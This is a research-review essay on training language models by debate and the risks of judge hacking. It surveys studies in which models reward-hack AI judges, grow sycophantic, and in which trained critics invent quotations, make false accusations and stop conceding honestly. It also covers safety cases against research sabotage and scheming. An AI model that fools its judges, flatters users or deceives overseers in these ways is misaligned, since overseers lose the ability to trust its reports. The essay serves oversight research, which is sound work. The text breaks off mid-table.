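Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested, which have long since been replaced. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

To find out where the sycophancy came from, they analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for use in training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although truthfulness also helped. They then examined the model that predicted ratings for Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, this model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the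 mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic answer higher almost half the time. Training Claude 2 on these ratings increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training began.

More recent work suggests a smaller human contribution. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) pointed out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They graded responses from three collections of human comparisons and subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable response from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where the user deserved agreement.

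The averages combine kinds of question with very different results, however. When a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, the difference was 23.4 points in a collection from visitors to a public website. It was −2.3 points in another collection, for which researchers had recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Whether judges reward agreement can therefore depend on who they are and what researchers ask them to judge.

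Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in publicly available models that predict human ratings. They wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and compared the scores for agreeing and correcting responses. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These models err in the same way as the predictable judge in the example, scoring true answers higher on most questions, while stronger selection makes the answers worse on the rest.

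An AI judge's instructions can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for admirable qualities. The criteria for supportiveness penalised responses that "challenge the user's position", although nobody had asked for flattery. The researchers then chose 20 qualities likely to encourage flattery. For each one, they trained one small model to display the quality and another to display its opposite. After 10 steps of training, the models rewarded for the quality agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those rewarded for the opposite. After 1,000 steps the difference was 2.95 points, and it was still growing when training ended. The effect was small even though the qualities were selected to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen qualities gave mixed results.

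### A judge that approves more while accuracy stands still

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a much larger effect. A small language model answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training made it favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of its answers that it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct had stayed at about 20%.

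The cause was the reward, not the training method. When Zhou used the same method but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient. The effect also extended beyond one judge, as models from two other companies accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training. Their acceptance rates rose from 48% to 57% and from 76% to 92%.

The accuracy of 20% was partly artificial, because Zhou had prevented the model from reasoning at length before it answered. Low accuracy leaves more room for the judge to overrate the model, since that can happen only on answers the model gets wrong. At 20% accuracy, the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 80 points, and at 90%, by at most 10. When the model could reason normally, its accuracy was much higher and the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points. Current models would make few mistakes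 on these problems, but people want debate for questions at the edge of what models can do, where models make more mistakes that a judge could miss.

Chance also plays a part. In a repetition with a different model, the judge became more generous in three of five training runs. A developer who saw only one of the other two runs could not conclude that the judge was safe to train against.

The judge in the main experiment could catch most of these errors. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, against 71.9% when the instructions only told it to recalculate. Seeing a finished answer seems to have made the judge more likely to accept it. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, which can't be assumed in debate.

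### Three ways the error could feed on itself

So far the judge has stayed the same while the model changed. Three further loops could also change the judge or the standards behind it.

**A judge model copies human bias.** In the original plan for debate, a model trained on human verdicts would judge most debates. If people favour confident speakers, this model will learn to favour them too, and will apply that preference to far more debates than people could read. Researchers have observed each step of this process in ordinary RLHF: human comparisons are biased, models trained on such comparisons learn the same bias, and sycophancy increases when those models select the responses. Nobody has yet traced a single human bias through all these steps in a debate system.

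A judge trained to imitate another judge also adds errors of its own. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger AI judge, then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored immediately, the models learned to earn almost perfect scores from them while the stronger judge rated the models lower and lower. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's ratings rose too, but only because the models had found a kind of deceptive output that also fooled the stronger judge. This suggests that a judge that imitates the stronger judge more closely can also pass on more of its weaknesses.

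Kenton and colleagues expect each generation of models to judge the next. Suppose the first judge is wrong on 20% of questions and the model it trains adopts those errors. If that model then becomes the judge and also misjudges 10% of the remaining questions, it is wrong on 28%. A third judge that adds errors at the same rate is wrong on about 35%. Later judges would not correct the inherited errors, because they would reject the true answers to those questions.

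This compounding has not been observed. Zhou's experiment came close, since one model both answered and judged, but its answers changed more than its judging did. Even the untrained version of the model, acting as judge, accepted 89% of the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 65% of the wrong answers it gave before training. The loop also requires that a model trained to defend a false claim believe it when judging, which may not happen. The model might learn to say whatever wins and still recognise the truth when another model says it.

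**Judges' standards may shift.** Judges who read thousands of polished arguments might come to expect that style and mark down a plain, hesitant answer. Training on those verdicts would then make the next debaters even more polished. The nearest evidence is that sycophantic answers can reinforce users' false beliefs, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, but this concerns what people believe about a subject rather than how they judge arguments. Standards could also move the other way, since judges may tire of a trick they see often. Researchers could test for a shift by having judges rate the same old debates before and after several months of work, but no study of debate has done so.

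### How an opponent changes the loop

In all these training experiments, the model being trained to win approval had no opponent. In a debate, an opponent can point out that a statistic is invented. The effect on training depends on how often this changes the judge's verdict.

Suppose the opponent persuades the predictable judge to disregard the invented statistic in 30% of debates. The false answer still earns 0.7 on average and the true one 0.3, so training favours the lie. At 60%, the true answer earns more, and training starts to favour it. An opponent that starts below 50% can still rise above that rate, because training rewards each successful exposure and so makes exposures more common. Self-play should help, since the model that learned to invent statistics also plays the critic and may recognise its own methods.

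However, practice can't help if the judge doesn't respond. If the judge believes the explanation only 40% of the time, an opponent who exposes every invented statistic still loses 60% of those debates. The opponent also has to know that a claim is false, and two copies of the same model may share a mistaken belief.

An opponent could also make the tricks stronger. Without one, a model often stops finding new tricks early. This happened in Egashira and colleagues' experiment when the grader accepted almost every answer, because all the attempts then earned the same reward and the model had nothing further to learn from. In debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so when one side improves, the other can usually still gain by finding a new weakness in the judge. If a critic learns to expose invented statistics, the proposer gains by finding a trick that survives the criticism, perhaps a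 real statistic that misleads. The critic can also gain by making false accusations if the judge believes them.

Competition between outputs does not by itself stop a model from learning to deceive its judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained a model with a judge that chose the better of two outputs, and the model again learned to produce deceptive outputs that fooled stronger judges. Unlike in a debate, however, neither output could rebut the other. A rebuttal is most likely to help when it can point the judge to something definite, as in DeepMind's experiment on mathematics problems, where training with a critic reduced reward hacking.

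## Experiments that trained models by debate

Few teams have trained language models by debate, because doing so takes thousands of debates and repeated updates to a model. The first two experiments used QuALITY, the reading test in which the debaters can see a story but the judge can't.

### Early training on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported the earlier experiment in 2023, in a progress update from Anthropic. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument for an assigned answer without seeing the other's. The reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so a clear win brought a larger reward than a narrow one. The judge was also trained, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%.

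That rise can't be attributed to the debaters, because training the judge alone could have produced it. When Radhakrishnan compared debaters of different strength using the same judge, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to better verdicts. Accuracy also dropped sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, so a more skilled debater could win while arguing for the wrong answer. Self-play avoids such mismatches by having a model debate itself.

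In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed. At each turn the debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two drafts of its speech. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each draft, and the model learned to prefer the draft that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only learned to imitate earlier debate transcripts. In debates between two copies of the same model, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained model.

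Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while trained consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultants' second speech repeated the first. An AI judge that had no part in the training ranked the debaters almost exactly as the original judge did (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the original judge.

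Rebuttal contributed little to this result. Judges were right 77% of the time with debates and 75% when they read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. Judges were also as accurate after single-turn debates, which allowed no reply, as after longer ones. The benefit seems to have come from showing judges evidence for both answers, and from training each debater against an opponent who would gain an advantage if the debater offered no evidence. Software also checked the quotations, and one debater always defended the right answer, both of which help the right answer win.

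### DeepMind's experiment on mathematics

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without these advantages, letting the judge see the whole problem and not assigning the proposer an answer. The model in training was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

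The researchers compared three sources of reward: the judge's opinion of the solution alone, the judge's opinion after reading a critic's attack, and an answer key. The critic earned the share of the judge's votes that the proposer lost. In the first two conditions, the researchers used the answer key only for measurement.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, about 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. With the right solutions that the judge accepts (TP) or rejects (FN), and the wrong ones that it rejects (TN) or accepts (FP),

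coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 87% and a coefficient of 0.69. If the proposer then learns to be more convincing, the judge might accept 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 75%, but the coefficient drops to 0.33 because the judge now accepts almost every solution. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

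| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge after a critic's attack | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate's peak accuracy was about 2 points higher, which closed roughly 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Its accuracy also lasted, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

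Without a critic, the proposer learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unexplained shortcuts and declare some problems faulty. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions also imitated the voice of the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called the problem faulty, but it did not develop the same range of tricks. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge chose between two solutions that could not include criticism of each other.

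To look for the training cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. Both sides improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycles.

The 2-point difference is somewhat uncertain because it comes from three runs with the judge alone and four with debate. The answer key was used in only one run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledged that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

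Slower training may also explain the lasting accuracy, since it can delay reward hacking even if the critic contributes nothing. The debate runs made each update to the model a quarter as large to keep training stable, and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. Slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a further test with a weaker judge, verdicts held up better when the proposer could answer the critic than when the critic had the last word.

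### What the critics learned

The critics behaved much worse than the accuracy figures suggest. In early trials without a word limit, their attacks grew longer, they won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long arguments, as some people may, and the critics had learned to write them. The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning.

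These limits worked, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, training by debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the debaters. They found suitable restrictions by trial and error on problems with known answers. Without known answers, a developer could still notice a critic winning almost every time, but would find it harder to tell whether a particular limit had made the verdicts accurate.

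The critic has an advantage in this format because it reads the solution before deciding how to attack, while the proposer must prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this advantage, since it forces the proposer to write a solution that can survive hostile scrutiny.

The critic was instructed to be honest and to confirm that a solution was right if it found no important flaw. Early in training it often did so. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack. The reward discouraged conceding, because a critic that admitted a solution was right lost the votes to its opponent. Some of what the critic learned was useful, such as pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic formatting and language.

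Similarly, when Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first but later ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. Apparently, the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test of dishonesty, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following an instruction.

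The critics were most deceptive when the judge was weakened. The researchers stopped this judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, so it could seldom solve a problem itself. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and to falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

Letting the proposer reply made this judge's verdicts more reliable, and the proposer's accuracy came close to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics. But the proposer's replies, too, became emphatic and accused the critic of misconduct. Adding a reply made no difference with the normal judge.

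Part of the difficulty was that honest persuasion is hard to learn. In a separate test, the researchers kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic, which soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could often tell whether a solution was right but struggled to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn much from them, or too hard to change.

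### How the proposer can improve while the critic gets worse

A model can learn good mathematics from debates full of bluster because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. A critic that attacks everything makes all the attempts lose more often, but a correct solution can still do better than a wrong one, and the proposer learns from that difference.

The following invented figures show how this works when 80% of solutions are right.

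| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful critic | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 78% |
| Harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |
| Critic who always wins | 0% | 0% | None | 20% |
| No critic, persuasive proposer | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 79% |

With the harsh critic, the judge does no better than chance, but a right solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. Without a critic, 79% of the verdicts are correct, but the proposer gains almost nothing by being right and would gain more by improving its tone. The critic that always wins gives the proposer no reason to prefer right answers, which is probably close to what happened in the trials without word limits.

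The critic's behaviour may not matter much if developers use only the proposer's opening answer after training, as Kenton and colleagues intend. They compare the critic to a zealous defence lawyer and accept that it may lie. But in their experiment one model played both roles, so it learned to bluff as well as to solve problems. Accuracy on mathematics problems can't show whether the bluffing would carry over into the model's ordinary answers. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and sycophancy to future work.

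The explanation also depends on the critic's tricks working about equally well against right and wrong solutions. In mathematics, an appeal for a harsh verdict works much the same way whether the answer is 12 or 13. But a critic can use a prejudice like the one in the theft example against only one of the answers. If the judge accepts the false accusation 40% of the time and the true claim of the distrusted suspect's innocence 30% of the time, training rewards the false accusation.

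### Why other experiments found something different

At about the same time, a separate team trained debaters on mathematics and put more emphasis on judge hacking, in work that Kenton and colleagues describe as the closest to their own. The proposer became more accurate during training, and when the judge was weak, it did better with a critic than without one. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. Sometimes the critic first agreed with the solution, then argued against it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

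The two experiments therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the proposer improved, but a critic could exploit the judge. They differ mainly in whether the judge's overall performance held up. Kenton and colleagues limited critics to 150 words, while the other team allowed far longer speeches. The other team also used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to limit how long the model could reason, which may have made the critic worse at finding real mistakes. When most solutions are right, a critic also has few real mistakes to find and more reason to invent them.

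Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied the same question without updating any model. For each problem they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to every critique. That comes to about 52,500 model calls and roughly $500 per problem. They could then calculate how best-of-N selection would affect each side. For example, if a proposer draws ten times at random from the 50 solutions and keeps the one the judge likes most, the judge's overall favourite has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw.

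On programming problems, choosing the solutions that most impressed the judge raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Debate also worked better than giving the proposer more text to think in. On formal mathematical proofs, extra thinking helped more than debate, and replies lowered accuracy.

Selecting the critic's most effective attacks did not clearly improve on an ordinary critic in any of the tests. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment, where early trials with a critic that did not learn did no better than the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

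The difference probably arises because selection can only pick from solutions the model can already write. A proposer choosing among 50 solutions has little chance of finding a trick that defeats a fixed critic, whereas one that trains for many steps can develop a trick gradually and then use it on every problem. Another DeepMind result supports this explanation. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, rewards from the answer key carried over much less well to new problems, while rewards from the judge carried over almost as well as before. Learning to earn rewards from the judge apparently transfers between problems more easily than learning mathematics. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks of this kind. Its main tests also covered only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

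Results were more discouraging for prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a version of it on QuALITY, using two models with a billion parameters each. Instead of learning to argue truthfully, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou believe this happened because of a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, not just because the models were small.

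That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Models this small struggle to divide a question about a long story into sensible parts, and the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, whereas the original protocol rewards each side according to contradictions in the estimates. Their experiment gives reason to worry that training may miss a good strategy even when one exists, but it isn't a fair test of the protocol with capable models.

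### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Developers want to know how much more capable than its judge a model can become before the judge's verdicts stop being useful. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tested whether this gap in ability matters as much as the quality of the judge. The experiments had no critic; two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems and trained on the approval of various AI judges.

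To separate the two explanations, Wang compared a judge six times the size of the model it was judging with a more capable judge five times the size of its model. If the gap between judge and model determined how long a judge could resist being fooled, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. But after about 26 training steps, the first judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected, while the second reached that point after about 90.

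Judges that were initially better at ranking right answers above wrong ones also tended to end up less fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 between initial skill and how far the judge was eventually fooled across the 12 combinations of model and judge. Size alone did not predict this well. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up anywhere from 37% to 85% fooled, depending on which company or institute had built them.

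This is useful evidence that a developer should test the judge and not just measure how much larger it is than the model it judges. But Wang's 12 combinations were too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiments provide little evidence about judges weaker than the models they judge, the case that matters most for scalable oversight. DeepMind's experiment with a weakened judge can't separate the two effects either, because weakening a judge lowers its quality and widens the gap at the same time.

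### Training on human verdicts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trained debaters directly on human verdicts. In the closest experiment, by Arnesen and colleagues, the AI judge had learned from human verdicts collected in experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. This training made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic. It may also have passed on some human preferences, but the people who gave those verdicts were practised or carefully screened, and Arnesen and colleagues did not ask people to judge the trained debaters.

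The plan Bowman described, which used a person's stated confidence as the reward, was only a proposed design. It would also have required debaters to support factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or a program that the judge could run.

Other experiments have used human reactions without a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's political opinion. An AI persuader then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and used the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 percentage points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model. Choosing replies by predicted human reaction can therefore make an AI system more persuasive, at least when no opponent contradicts it.

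Human feedback can also train useful critics. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to find faults in code. The models caught more faults than paid reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors people preferred the models' criticism to human criticism 63% of the time. But the models also reported faults that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with a critic caught about as many faults as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critics had no opponent defending the code, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from trying to win arguments.

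Some evidence suggests that training against an AI checker can produce work that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model learned to write solutions that a small AI verifier could assess. Its accuracy improved substantially, and contractors working under a time limit found its final solutions as easy to check as the ones it wrote before training. Training for correctness alone made solutions harder to follow. The result is encouraging for clarity, but the contractors were checking reasoning and had no strong feelings about the answers.

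Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that existing collections of debates rarely keep the full exchange, the evidence and the judge's reasons together. Without all three, it is hard to train a model to predict human verdicts, and even harder to find out which human biases the model has learned. The researchers propose recording all three, along with details such as speaking order and the judge's expertise.

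People may also play a smaller part than originally proposed. If each generation of models judges the next, as Kenton and colleagues expect, people would mainly write the rules of the debate and audit the results. A single attempt at a long task can already run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to judge quickly. Human bias could still enter through the rules and audits, or through the human preferences that developers used to train the AI judge.

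### What mathematics can show about human bias

Math problems with an AI judge are well suited to studying how training leads debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Researchers can use the answer key to see when the judge rewards a wrong answer, and they can run far more debates than people could read. These experiments show that debaters will find and use a fixed judge's mistakes, that an opponent can limit the damage, and that debaters rewarded for winning stop following instructions to be honest. None of these findings depends on the judge being an AI, so they probably apply to human judges in some form.

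It is unclear how strongly these results apply to human judges. An AI judge that is swayed by bold type and invented quotations may be easier to fool than a person who can check the solution and see that a quotation is false. A person may be easier to fool in other situations, such as when they are tired or when the answer concerns a rival political party. Results from AI judges can also lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much debate helps people. Carro and colleagues found that people learned from debates that did little for most of their AI judges.

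Debates about mathematics don't test the biases that matter most in public disputes. Few people are attached to a particular solution of an equation, and a decisive error is often in a single line that a judge can check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions. Their experiment therefore can't show whether an opposing debater would keep a judge from accepting a false answer that the judge wants to believe.

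Researchers could study this without training a model on human verdicts. They could take debates from the beginning and end of an existing training run, remove any sign of which is which, and ask people to judge them. If people judged the later debates less accurately, the debaters would have learned tricks that work on people as well as on the AI judge. Repeating the test with questions on which the judges hold strong opinions would show whether those tricks work better when they support what a judge already believes.

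## Protecting verdicts from errors that judges share

If debaters learn a trick that works on nearly everybody, replacing the judge won't help, and a panel of judges will usually agree on the wrong verdict. A debate can still reach the right answer if it avoids the questions that people reliably get wrong, or if the judging process makes those mistakes less common.

### A debate that allows for wrong answers

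Geoffrey Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats people as an oracle, the computer science term for a device that answers questions without showing how. The human oracle answers small questions, such as whether one step of an argument follows from the step before. A larger procedure chooses the questions and combines the answers into a verdict. Running the whole procedure would mean following every argument and counterargument, which would take far too long, so debate follows a single line of argument instead.

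The result is safe only if the full procedure reaches an acceptable verdict from the answers people actually give, including the wrong ones. Repeating a question removes only random mistakes, so avoiding systematic ones requires asking a different question.

Sometimes a debater can easily protect the verdict from an error that all the judges share by splitting the question into smaller ones. Suppose the debate is about whether a patient who tests positive for a rare disease probably has it. One person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. If asked directly, the judges always say yes. An honest debater can instead ask them how many of 100,000 people have the disease (100), how many of those test positive (99), and how many of the 99,900 healthy people test positive by mistake (999). So only 99 of the 1,098 people who test positive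 are ill, or 9%. Judges who get each step right will correctly conclude that the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

In the theft example, by contrast, suppose the two suspects accuse each other and there is no other evidence. Every line of argument ends with the question of whose story is more believable, and the judges' distrust of one suspect leads them to the wrong answer. More debate won't help, but a train ticket showing that the distrusted suspect was in another city could let the judges reach the right answer despite their prejudice. The honest debater could also ask whether the judges would believe the same story from someone else, but that works only if they recognise their own double standard.

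Irving considers it unrealistic to expect a procedure to avoid every systematic error, and proposes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob can replace some of the judge's answers with his own, as long as his rule for choosing which answers to replace applies to at most a share ε of all questions.

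If Alice's claim is false and depends on a human error, Bob can correct the error and win. But he can also replace correct answers when her claim is true. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally common, and ε is 0.2%, so Bob can replace two answers. If Alice's case that a suspect was out of town depends on one train ticket, Bob replaces the judge's answer about the ticket and she loses. If she has five separate records and the procedure follows the majority, Bob would have to replace three answers, so she wins. The rule protects against false claims, but it also rejects true ones that depend on a single piece of evidence.

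Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject a particular answer. Testing the copy on randomly chosen questions shows whether it rejects too many answers. But the copy must work out which answers to reject before it knows how the debate will go, and Irving does not yet know how to remove that requirement.

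ε also depends on which questions researchers count, since trained debaters may seek out the ones that people get wrong. Researchers can record the questions that debaters bring to judges, but further training will change those questions, so a single measurement of the judges' error rate would soon be out of date.

### How many errors to allow for

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Researchers can measure people's error rate experimentally only on questions whose right answers they know, and debate is meant for questions whose answers they don't know.

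Dai also offered an example in which even a tiny ε is too much. The judge is not a human but an oracle that correctly answers whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of the answers about all programs, so Bob can replace every one of them without exceeding his limit. Unless Alice can prove for herself what the program does, she may lose even though the oracle was never wrong.

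Irving replied that there are roughly two options. For some questions, a larger, more expert team with more time can give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary judges' answers gives some idea of ε. The other is to raise ε until the system can no longer make progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing".

With the alternative, a developer learns how much protection the system can have and still be useful, which may be less than the judges' mistakes require. If judges are wrong on 2% of questions and the system stops being useful when ε reaches 1%, a developer who sets ε just below 1% has a useful system without the guarantee. Irving also didn't address Dai's example about computer programs in his reply. Another commenter objected that a single rate is too simple a model of human error, because some causes mostly add noise while others,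 such as manipulation, push judges in a predictable direction.

### What a safety case needs from people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. Training by debate is supposed to keep the agent honest in all but a small share of cases.

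The argument depends on two limits on systematic error. People must not be wrong too often, and a model that imitates them must not disagree with them too often. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and the model disagrees with them on 3%, the model is wrong on at most 5%.

Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may do badly elsewhere. On questions without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows what error rate would be low enough. Evidence for the second limit is also hard to get, because the model that imitates people might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Tests might show that the model is unable to deceive in this way, but probably not once models are very capable.

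Buhl and colleagues reduce the problem by restricting the agent to technical questions and excluding questions of value. They expect moral and emotional bias to matter less on technical questions, though people will still sometimes reason badly. Even so, they think good human input will be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

A false argument can also succeed when the judges make no mistakes. A debater might use "safe" to mean "passed the tests" in one part of an argument and "will do no harm" in another. A judge who sees only one part will find nothing wrong with it. Cross-examination can expose the change in meaning, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol envisioned in the safety case, does not expose it.

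For important outputs, such as a finished research paper, Buhl and colleagues would run several debates and use the output only if it passed every time. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of passing a bad paper, only one bad paper in 1,000 would pass three debates. But if judges always overlook the paper's flaw, it will pass all three.

### Ten papers with one assumption

In 2026, Buhl, Pfau and Irving returned to the subject with Aleksandr Bowkis, also of UK AISI, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They are more doubtful there, mainly because judging whether an AI system is safe requires combining many pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

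In their example, AI agents write ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten might rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. If we treat the results as independent, the ten papers multiply the odds that the system is not scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which reduces the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about (90% × 0.1%) + (10% × 50%), or 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

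Debate works best on a deductive argument, where the conclusion must be right if every step is right. Here each of the ten papers can be sound within its stated uncertainty while the overall conclusion is badly wrong. An opponent can point out that the papers share a theory, but it is hard for the judge to estimate how much that weakens their combined evidence. Prover-estimator debate requires the estimator to assess how the parts of a question depend on one another, but Bowkis and colleagues still regard the problem as unsolved for existing protocols.

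Some connections are also hard to find. Suppose you toss two fair coins and note how each one lands and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A judge who compared papers two at a time would miss a link like this.

One proposal is to have an AI agent distil a large body of research into a few new studies. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the score. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to worry about, but the idea is untested. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that choosing and training judges, better software and structured deliberation will probably not be enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited.

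### What a majority vote can and cannot remove

Using a jury reduces the influence of any one judge's mistakes, but it helps less when the judges make mistakes on the same questions. The table shows how often a majority is right when every judge is wrong on 30% of questions. In the middle column, all the judges make the same mistake on 20% of questions, and each judge independently errs on 12.5% of the rest.

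| Judges | Independent mistakes | Partly shared mistakes | Entirely shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 70% |
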